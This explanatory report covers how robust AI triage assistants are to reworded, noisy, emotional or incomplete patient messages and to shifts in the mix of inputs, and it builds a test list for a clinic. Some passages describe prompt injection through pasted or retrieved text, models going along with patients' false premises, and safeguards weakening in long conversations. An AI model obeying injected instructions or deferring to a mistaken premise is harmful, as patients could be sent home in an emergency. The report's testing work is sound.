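Acc₀ is accuracy on the original instructions and Acc_para is accuracy on the reworded ones. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers calculated similar ratios for two other conditions. In one, tools failed at random, for example by timing out. In the other, the tools' interfaces changed, with fields renamed or reordered, or dates in a different format.

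Most models scored close to the maximum for tool faults and changed interfaces, but their scores for rewording varied widely. This is somewhat surprising, since a failed tool seems like a more serious problem than a reworded instruction. The reason may be that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such message. The newest models generally showed modest improvements.

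This suggests that patients' typing deserves more attention in the clinic than the layout of the medicines list, but the evidence on data formats is limited. Rabanser and colleagues used changes of medium strength and warn that these cover only some of the changes agents encounter in practice. Because the ratio compares average accuracy, it also misses changes from right to wrong answers that are offset by changes from wrong to right.

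### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. Many older studies used a program that accepts only a fixed form of answer, or compared the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write a reply. A right answer in an unexpected form can then be marked wrong.

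One study tested 7 models on 6 test sets, using 12 versions of the instructions for each. The accuracy of one model, Gemma 2, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% under the old scoring method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Two different judges gave nearly identical results, although model judges can be unstable themselves. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as steady as the judge, so the remedy is accurate scoring of any kind.

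This is a strong objection to the older figures, but the paper's own human check shows that some sensitivity to phrasing remains. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of stability. The other 27% got a right answer under some instructions and a wrong one under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this share was 48%. Average accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. That may be acceptable for an exam score, but not when wrong answers could harm patients.

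Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the required answer format but not the questions, so their results apply more to the clinic's standing instructions than to patients' messages.

Strict scoring also resembles real use, where software has to read the model's reply. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the instructions ask for a reply with a field named "answer". After a change of vocabulary, the model still gives the correct diagnosis but names the field "My answer is". A human marker would accept this reply, but an app that looks for "answer" would find nothing. The clinic should count unreadable replies as failures, and when the app receives one, it should send the message to the nurse.

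Alkaeed's overall results are the only medical ones here, and they are weak evidence. The share of valid replies fell from 98–99% to about 96% when words changed, and to 93–95% when sentence structure changed. The study used 100 exam questions and old models such as GPT-3.5, and relied heavily on text-similarity scores, which can fail to detect that a "no" was dropped.

The most recent evidence against sensitivity to wording comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its test set, ProtectionBench, describes situations in which someone must choose which of two things to deal with first. In one, it starts to rain on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers measured how often models put the person or animal first even though it was at little risk. To test whether this depended on wording, they had a model rewrite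 all 285 prompts, discarded the 23 rewrites that at least one of two model judges rejected, and gave the rest to four recent models.

The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval ran from −6.3 to +0.3 points, so a large effect is unlikely. For Jev 1.13, it ran from −22.3 to +9.8, so a substantial change remains possible. Li and colleagues point out that the result covers only their own rewrites and does not show that every rewording would be harmless. The rewrites were in polished English. The check compared overall rates, so it could have missed individual answers that flipped in opposite directions.

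The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Romanou and colleagues found the most consistent losses from typing errors and damaged words, which Li and colleagues did not test. Both groups found that model-written paraphrases had small average effects on most models, with GPT-5 as the main exception. The human check by Hua and colleagues and the count by Lunardi and colleagues both suggest that many individual answers change while averages move far less. No study here tested dialect or compared languages, so a clinic has no figure for the effect of either.

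In 2023 Sclar and colleagues published FormatSpread, a method for finding the best and worst formats for a prompt. They found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. That figure is the largest in this literature and still appears in recent work, but a clinic should not use it to estimate today's risk, because it compares extreme formats and comes from models of that time.

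### Training models to be less sensitive

Developers can reduce a model's sensitivity to phrasing by training it on several wordings of each instruction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), examines why the benefit is limited. In training, every example produces a gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings of an instruction pointed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these gradients, which cancels out about a fifth of their size.

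For each parameter, Sadrieh's two methods average only the gradients that point in the same direction as most of the wordings' gradients. In models where training could adjust all parameters, this nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods, including adding more wordings, improved accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers steadier.

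A clinic that rents a commercial model can't train it this way, though it can ask the supplier what training the model has had. Sadrieh also found that, on average, 54% of the variability came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example, and that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for all examples. The clinic manager is therefore unlikely to find one version of the standing instructions that works best for every case. An edit that improves the labels for chest pain may worsen those for babies' rashes.

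### What the clinic keeps on its list

The team keeps six phrasing changes, in this order:

1. **Everyday words for danger signs.** The tidy paraphrases in the studies say little about this change, and the example of the heart attack shows how much harm it could do. Clinicians should collect the expressions that patients really use for each danger sign and pair them with the clinical terms.
2. **Typing errors and damaged words, several at a time.** These had the most consistent effect on accuracy, and people who are ill and typing on a phone will make them. Testers should put the errors in the words that decide the label. "Chset pain" may mislead the model, and it also gets past the filter, which looks for the exact phrase "chest pain".
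3. **Fragments and a different order.** The direct evidence on order is weak. But in the conversations between nurses and patients described earlier, models relied heavily on the opening complaint, and a patient may mention the stiff neck last.
4. **Dialect and second-language English.** The clinic's boundary includes these messages, and nobody has shown that the assistant handles them safely. Any errors would also fall repeatedly on the same groups of patients.
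5. **Edits to the standing instructions.** One edit affects every message from that day on. The team should run all its test pairs again after each edit, and check that the app can still read the replies.
6. **The format of ages and medicines.** Current models seem to cope well with changed formats, but a software update reaches every patient at once and may drop a unit or a dose. A short check after each update costs little.

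The team turns an entry into a candidate event by adding a consequence. For the second entry, it could write: "A patient misspells 'chest pain', the model labels the message *self-care*, the filter misses it, and the patient stays at home while having a heart attack."

The team leaves padding and layout off its list. Padding lowered the scores of the two commercial models by less than two points at worst, and the app can remove stray quotation marks and blank lines before the model receives the message. It can also turn lists into plain sentences, provided no words are lost. If the clinic later switches to a small open model, the team puts padding back on the list, because it lowered those models' scores by more than 20 points at worst. The team includes only a few test pairs for formal rewrites, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, because patients seldom write that way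 and such rewrites did little damage in most of the models tested.

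## Listing changes in content and context

When the content of a message changes, not just its wording, the team must first decide whether the label should change too. A few facts in a patient's message, such as the symptom, when it started and which medicines she takes, should determine its label. The message also includes her mood, hints about her age and sex, a story about the weekend and perhaps her own theory of what is wrong. Harm can result if this other material affects the model's output, or if one of the facts that should determine the label is missing or false.

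### Irrelevant detail

A language model calculates each new token from all the text before it. A part of the calculation called attention sets how much each earlier token contributes, and even an irrelevant sentence usually contributes something. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention in a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using simple arithmetic problems with a useless sentence added, such as a remark about the likely weights of a cat and a dog. The model gave far more attention to the added sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the extra text misleading the model.

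Adding irrelevant details to a problem can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to mathematics problems in Bengali, and the accuracy of one model with three billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did better, but their accuracy still fell by 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text. All of these models were small, and the best commercial ones probably lose less accuracy.

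The type of detail also mattered. Numbers that belonged to a different person or object did the most damage, and families often include them in their messages. A mother might write that her two-month-old has a temperature of 38.9, and that his brother, who had the same cold, was 37.2 this morning. If the assistant uses the brother's temperature, it may label the message *self-care*, although a fever in such a young baby needs urgent attention.

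Rambling messages are harder to test fairly. Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, had a language model write 3,600 descriptions of illness, each in a plain, a rambling and a very rambling version. They trained three small models on plain text. One of them, BERT, was 98.3% accurate on plain text but 79.2% accurate on the most rambling text. These models are too small and old to indicate how a current assistant would do. The added text can also be medically relevant. In the published example, the plain version describes psoriasis, but the most rambling one adds hives, pollen and a cat, which might reasonably lead a doctor to suspect an allergy. A clinician should therefore check any "irrelevant" text before testers add it to a message.

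### Tone, and signs of who is writing

Most of the evidence that compares models with clinicians comes from three related studies by a group at MIT: *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) and *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed cases that mentioned pregnancy, prostate cancer or other matters specific to one sex. A language model then rewrote the remaining cases to swap the patient's sex, remove all signs of it, make the tone more emotional or make the patient sound unsure. All three studies asked language models the same yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, should come in, and needs a test, referral or other medical resource.

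*The Medium is the Message* tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, on a little over 200 cases. Some came from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, and others described invented cancer patients. The researchers also added typing errors, spaces, capitals and exclamation marks, for nine changes in all. To allow for chance, they measured how often a model's advice changed when they sent the same message again, and counted only changes beyond that rate.

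On average, the advice about managing at home changed in about 7 more cases per 100. An emotional tone had the largest effect, at about 13 per 100. Advice to stay at home given to patients who needed more care rose by about 4 points on average and 6 points with an emotional tone. Overall accuracy did not change. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9% rise in advice to manage at home, which overstates it because the paper's figure counts changes in both directions.

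No doctor read the altered messages in that study, so doctors might have changed their advice too. The researchers also used the smallest of the four models to write the changes in sex and tone and to extract the recommendations from all the models' replies.

**Do people change their answers too?** For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, 36 medical students read 800 texts made from 200 cases, with three students for each text. The researchers compared them with GPT-4, the same two Llama 3 models and a larger Palmyra-Med. They concluded that changes of sex and tone affected the models more than the students, based on a measure called mutual information:

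MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original text, b is the answer to the altered one, and P is the share of cases with that answer or pair of answers. MI is high when the first answer predicts the second well. But it is a poor measure of steadiness when nearly all the answers are the same, as they were for the models, which almost never advised patients to manage at home. If a model answers "no" for all 100 cases in both versions, its MI is 0 even though its answers never change. If students answer "yes" for half of the cases and then change ten answers, five in each direction, they are less steady than the model, but their MI is 0.53 (using logarithms to base 2). The students' higher scores may therefore come partly from their more varied answers.

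In the same study, GPT-4 turned written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries. These changes affected the students' advice much more than the models'. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. The clinic should therefore show the nurse the patient's own words, even if it later adds summaries to save her time.

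*Sense and Sensitivity* provides the best comparison of whether doctors and models change their answers. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 sets of answers on 2,454 texts, three for each text. The full set had 6,232 texts made from 1,954 cases, and five models answered each text three times. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of the three physicians who read the original.

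The physicians' majority view differed between the original and the rewritten text in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the type of change. Part of this is probably ordinary disagreement, since different physicians generally read the two versions. But some physicians must have read more than one version of the same case, although the paper says none did, because a message with five versions needed 15 readings and there were only ten physicians. Some of them may have remembered a case and repeated their answer, which would make physicians look more consistent than they are.

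The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on the original texts and, for the cases they kept, how many points it changed after rewriting.

| Who answered | Accuracy on originals | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
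| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89.7% | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 89.9% | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 78.1% | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 74.2% | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The physicians' figures are steady largely because the researchers had removed the cases in which the physicians' majority view changed. The models' figures are more informative because they show answers getting worse on cases where physicians saw no reason to change the advice. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma deserve less attention because, even on the original texts, both models scored lower than a program that always gave the most common answer, which would have scored about 84% to 85%.

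GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the originals. On the cases the researchers kept, its accuracy on visits fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded unsure, but only from 98.2% to 95.2% when the patient's sex was different. Tone seems to have affected this model more. Qwen2.5 lost 14 to 20 points on visits with every type of rewrite. It may have been reacting to the rewriting itself, but the study had no neutral rewrite to test this.

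In one case, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and asked whether it was a side effect of treatment. The unsure version added little more than the words "some" and "likely". The physicians wanted to see the patient and order a test in both versions, but this small change led four of the five models to stop recommending either a visit or a test. In another case, an unsure description of stomach pain led all five models to recommend a test that the physicians thought unnecessary.

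The average direction of the errors also differed between studies. In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages more often led to too little care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models already recommended too much care, and rewriting often made this worse. The clinic should test for errors in both directions but rank a missed emergency higher.

A message's tone or a patient's sex may affect a model's advice because models learn which words tend to occur together. If hedged messages in the training data mostly concerned minor problems, hedging may make *self-care* more probable. Removing words such as "she" may not hide a patient's sex. *The Medium is the Message* had models predict patients' sex after these words were removed, and found that the advice differed between predicted men and predicted women.

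The evidence that models treat women worse is mixed. In the 2025 study, models more often wrongly advised women not to see a clinician, and extra spaces caused about 7% more errors for women than for men. In the 2026 study, most differences between the sexes were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest exception was MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate about visits for women on the original texts. Because models differ, the clinic has to test the one it uses.

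The assistant doesn't receive the patient's sex from the records, but a phrase such as "my husband says" can suggest it. In one candidate event that combines such a cue with tone, a 58-year-old woman writes that her jaw aches, she feels sick and she is "probably being silly". The assistant labels her message *self-care*, although it would label the same symptoms *emergency* if a man described them plainly. For some complaints, sex should affect the label, for example when pain low in the abdomen could come from a pregnancy outside the womb. Clinicians should list these complaints.

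Companies released all the models in these studies between 2023 and 2025 and have since replaced most of them. Newer models may be less sensitive to changes in input, but the clinic shouldn't assume so until it has tested its own.

### Missing and contradictory facts

Some messages have no correct label until the patient gives more information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models advise patients on what care they need, gives the example of a person who reports feeling dizzy. If the person then mentions weakness on one side of the body, the case is an emergency, but if they have only skipped a meal and soon feel better, self-care may be enough. The clinic's assistant has to choose one of three labels from the first message alone, and it will probably choose the one that suits most dizzy people. A man having a stroke could then receive advice to drink some water and lie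 down.

Common test methods can hide this problem. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested a triage tool on simulated patients based on hospital records. The simulated patients couldn't answer "not sure", and they answered "no" when asked about any symptom that the record of their illness didn't mention. A real patient who lives alone may not know whether his speech is slurred. A test that treats every unknown symptom as absent can't show whether a tool handles such patients safely. The clinic's test messages should include some with a deciding fact removed, and testers should expect the assistant to pass those to the nurse.

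Facts can also contradict each other, because the assistant combines the patient's message with the clinic's records. Suppose a mother uses her own account to write "won't feed and very sleepy since last night" about her baby. The message is accurate, and so is the age of 34 in the records, but that age is the mother's. The assistant therefore takes the message to be about a tired adult with a poor appetite and chooses *self-care*.

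Medicines lists cause a similar problem when a hospital has started a patient on a blood thinner and the clinic's list doesn't show it yet. If the patient mentions the drug, the assistant has to believe her over the list. If the list shows a drug but she says she takes none, it's less clear which is right, because she may have stopped taking it last week or forgotten about it. The safe rule is to use whichever version leads to the more urgent label and tell the nurse about the conflict.

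### False premises and patients' own opinions

Patients often include a diagnosis in their question. For example, one might write, "My usual migraine is back and my arm has gone numb. Can I take a second tablet?" The patient assumes that this is a migraine. A model that answers on that assumption may give correct advice about tablets and miss a possible stroke. Training adds to this risk because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

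OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example outside triage. A user who has gone two nights without sleep tells ChatGPT that they feel invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity. OpenAI was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

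Opinions from other people can have the same effect, as in the ChatGPT Health test described earlier. Testers at the clinic can add "it's probably nothing" or "my wife thinks I'm fussing" to messages that contain a danger sign, and check that the label doesn't become less urgent.

### Long conversations

In the same August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published the statement after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The statement is good evidence that the failure happens, because OpenAI was admitting a problem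 with its own product, but OpenAI did not report how often it happens.

One likely mechanism is that the standing instructions and the first sign of danger make up a shrinking share of the text the model processes. Developers may also train and test mostly on short exchanges.

To address this problem, OpenAI announced a model update in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder reported that the new model was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. OpenAI later gave its models short summaries of safety-related context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in tests about harm to others. Even so, failure in a few per cent of such conversations would be serious for a service with many users.

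In shorter medical conversations, models can fail in a different way, by giving too much weight to the opening complaint. Srirag and colleagues note that human clinicians also tend to hold on to first impressions, including in emergency medicine.

Conversation does not always make a model more sensitive to irrelevant changes. *The Medium is the Message* says it does, but its own figures give little support for this. On about 1,300 exam-style cases, changes to the patient's sex, the spelling and the layout lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in a multi-turn conversation and 7.5 points in a single written case.

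The clinic's assistant reads each message separately, so a long conversation can't weaken its safeguards. If the clinic adds follow-up questions, the team will need candidate events in which a danger sign appears late in the conversation, and others in which the assistant later ignores an early one.

### Retrieved documents, images and text from outsiders

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input. Documents that look relevant but don't apply can mislead the model. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) replaced harmless filler in long inputs with increasing amounts of misleading text. In most tests, the first tenth of the misleading text caused much more than a tenth of the total loss in accuracy. Removing most of the misleading documents from the search results may therefore achieve little if a few remain.

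Suppose the clinic lets its assistant search its patient leaflets. A man on a blood thinner writes that he has bumped his head, and the assistant finds both the current leaflet and an old one that tells healthy adults to rest at home. The assistant follows the old leaflet and gives him that advice. The clinic could prevent this by deleting outdated leaflets and marking which patients each leaflet covers.

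Irrelevant objects in an image can mislead a model. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with the models they were built from. The reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often, and all models mentioned them much more in wrong answers than in correct ones. Reasoning helped with the mathematics problems described above, but here it gave the model more opportunities to treat an irrelevant object as evidence. If the clinic accepted photographs, a tube of eczema cream next to a child's rash might lead the assistant to diagnose eczema when the child has meningitis.

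An outsider can also write text meant to control the system. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document, an email or a web page as an instruction. The user may never see that sentence. Each channel an outsider can write to therefore needs its own candidate events, with a description of who could write there, what the system could do as a result and who would be harmed. An agent that can send messages or change records needs more of these events than an assistant that only chooses a label. At the clinic, the only such channel is text patients paste into their messages.

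### The content changes on the clinic's list

The team keeps seven content changes, with the most urgent first.

| Content change | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|
| A deciding fact is missing | Pass the message to the nurse without a label |
| The patient or a relative plays down the symptoms, or supplies a diagnosis | Never choose a less urgent label because of the opinion |
| The message is about someone other than the account holder | Ignore the age and medicines in the records, and pass the message to the nurse |
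| The message and the records disagree about medicines | Use the version that leads to the more urgent label, and tell the nurse |
| The patient sounds unsure or emotional | Keep the same label if the symptoms are the same |
| The message includes another person's symptoms or readings, or a long story | Choose the label that the patient's own symptoms require |
| The message suggests the patient's sex | Keep the same label, except for complaints on the clinicians' list |

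Missing facts rank first because patients' opening messages are often incomplete and the assistant cannot ask for more in the present design. Messages about another person rank high because parents will send them every week, and the app can reduce the risk by asking, "Who is this message about?"

The team adds two entries for deliberate changes. If pasted text contains instructions to the model, the label must be the same as it would be without them. Overstated symptoms are harder to handle because the assistant can't tell an exaggeration from a real emergency, so the clinic accepts the more urgent label and records the delay to other patients as the harm.

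The team leaves long conversations, photographs and retrieved leaflets off the list for now because the assistant doesn't use them. The team writes into the scope statement that it must reopen the list and add the relevant candidate events before anyone switches on one of these features.

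## Listing changes in the mix of inputs across time and place

Distribution shift changes the mix of inputs rather than the phrasing or content of single messages, and it can cause failures even when every message looks ordinary. Developers commonly report accuracy on examples they held back from training. As Tan and colleagues point out, this assumes that inputs in real use have the same distribution as the training data, and they often don't.

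### Four ways the mix can change

Let x be an input, here a patient's message with the age and medicines from the records. Let y be the right answer, here the label that the patient turns out to have needed. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that the next input is x and its right label is y. It splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is how often each label is right for that input. Similarly, p(y) is how often each label is right overall, and p(x | y) is how often patients who need that label send each input. The table gives an invented harmful event for each kind of shift.

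| What changes | Usual name | Harmful event at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind of input occurs, p(x) | Covariate shift | Young families move in. The assistant is bad at messages about infants, and a baby who has stopped feeding gets *self-care* |
| How common each right answer is, p(y) | Prior probability shift | Meningitis breaks out at a nursery. A feverish child with a rash gets *appointment* and waits two days |
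| The right answer to the same input, p(y \| x) | Concept shift | A manufacturer finds that some insulin pens deliver too little. A patient with one of them reports high blood sugar and gets *appointment*, which was right last week |
| Inputs of a kind that never occurred in testing | Out-of-distribution input | A man pastes an alert from his new watch, which shows a dangerously low blood oxygen level. He mentions no symptoms, and gets *self-care* |

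The meningitis example needs some arithmetic. Suppose that in an ordinary month one feverish child in 1,000 has meningitis, and that parents mention a rash for 60% of the children with meningitis and 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a feverish child with a rash has meningitis is:

(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.6%

If one feverish child in 50 has meningitis during the outbreak, the same calculation gives 11%. Parents describe the illness exactly as before, but their descriptions should now get a more urgent label. A model trained on data from ordinary months can't account for this unless someone gives it information about the outbreak.

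The change in p(y) has also changed p(y | x), and parents will send more messages about rashes, which changes p(x). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that the shifts occur together more often than not, so a team shouldn't spend long deciding which name fits. The names are more useful for thinking of events, because each one brings to mind events that the others might not.

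Concept shift is the easiest to overlook, because comparing this month's messages about insulin with last month's may show no difference. The same paper warns that finding no measurable difference between two sets of data does not prove that no shift has occurred.

New kinds of input are difficult because the system usually answers anyway. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from freezing weather. It adds that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data.

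### How harm can rise while the model stays the same

Pai defines a model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often that input occurs. The model determines only 1(x), so a shift in Pr(x) can raise the failure rate even if the model doesn't change.

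For two groups, A and B, the sum reduces to E = w_A e_A + w_B e_B, where w is a group's share of the inputs and e is its error rate. In the invented example given earlier, A is adults and B is infants. The table shows the number of errors in 1,000 messages before and after the young families arrive.

| | Infants 5% | Infants 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about adults | 950 | 700 |
| Errors among them, at 1% | 9.5 | 7 |
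| Messages about infants | 50 | 300 |
| Errors among them, at 10% | 5 | 30 |
| Overall error rate | 1.45% | 3.7% |

If the clinic had agreed to accept an overall error rate of up to 2%, the assistant would have passed its test comfortably but exceeded the limit once more than about 11% of messages were about infants.

The overall error rate was already misleading before the families arrived. At 1.45%, the assistant looked safe, but a parent writing about a baby had a 10% chance of getting a wrong label. The average hid this because so few of the messages were about infants. The overall rate can even improve while the error rate for infants gets worse. If infants' share of messages later falls back to 5% and their error rate doubles to 20%, the overall rate drops from 3.7% to 1.95%.

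The clinic should therefore record error rates for each group, choosing groups for which the system is likely to misread messages and cause serious harm. A test set of 1,000 messages that copies today's mix would include only 50 about infants, which would give a very rough estimate of their error rate. The team can instead collect several hundred messages about infants, then use the group rates to calculate the overall error rate for any future mix.

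### What causes the mix to change

*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes changes over time from differences between settings. Both can come from the patients, how staff work or the tests they use.

**New places.** A wider range of surroundings gives a system more ways to fail. Tan and colleagues compare a cleaning robot in a flat with one in a park, which has to cope with weather, seasons and uneven ground. Moving a system can also be safe in one direction but not the other. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, models from academic hospitals worked in community hospitals, but models from community hospitals did not work in academic hospitals, probably because these treat more complicated patients.

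The mix of inputs to an AI system can change with new users and seasons, either slowly or suddenly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives rising life expectancy as an example of a gradual change, and the fall in deaths after a vaccination campaign as a sudden one.

**Devices and upstream software.** The National Academies list dirt on a sensor and updates to a sensor's software among the causes of changes in input. But the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no shift in the data when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test that helps to detect heart attacks, with a more sensitive version. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests.

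**Policies and record-keeping.** Hospitals began using new diagnosis codes during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, models trained on the older codes became less accurate from 2020 on because the frequency of the codes and the relationships between them had changed.

**People's reactions to the system.** *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns that a new algorithm can change how clinicians work, and therefore the data the algorithm receives. Patients may also change how they write once they know that software reads their messages first. Someone who wrote "tummy ache" and received a page of advice may write "severe abdominal pain" next time. If many patients do this, "severe" becomes weaker evidence of an emergency. Others may type a few keywords, as they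 would in a search engine, and leave out important details.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers commonly judge such models by the AUROC, the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

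Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.54 at the lowest-scoring hospital and 0.72 at the two highest. In one of the studies, from the University of Michigan, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the chosen alert level, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

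Differences between hospitals probably explain only part of the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, and Epic's own test did not define sepsis by clinical criteria. The spread among the independent results is better evidence of a shift. Nine of the 11 sites came from a single study, and their scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

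Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had made this adjustment. At these sites, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

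The new version's performance still varied between health systems. It did worst in the two systems that each consisted of a single large specialist hospital, where more patients had sepsis and it tended to start later in their stay. The risk score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's alert level. The local adjustments may account for some of this difference. Laboratory routines also affected how soon the model could give a usable score, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a usable score was available, compared with 10% at Emory.

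The study also shows how a system can influence the data that researchers use to judge it. The study's definition of sepsis relied partly on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

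The mix of hospital patients shifted suddenly in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts from the original model rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. The drop in patient numbers could only have raised the share to 14%, even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients or from patients with the new disease.

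Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can do harm, because staff who get too many may start to ignore them, and because treatment plans for bacterial sepsis may not suit COVID-19.

Slow changes can also cause harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimated the effect of using a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis. Compared with its performance on patients from 2008 to 2010, the model would miss one more of the 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89, a difference that staff would struggle to notice without counting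 the errors.

### Robotaxis on new roads

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Fox News. Freeways exposed the cars to new kinds of input, including ramp closures and coned-off lanes encountered at high speed.

Waymo explained what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed the software, and resumed on 25 June.

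Five of the six events in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on one day. Human drivers make different mistakes, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one unusual closure can cause many of them to make the same mistake within hours. An average failure rate per mile doesn't show this clustering. The clinic has the same problem, since an outbreak or a faulty update would affect many patients in the same week.

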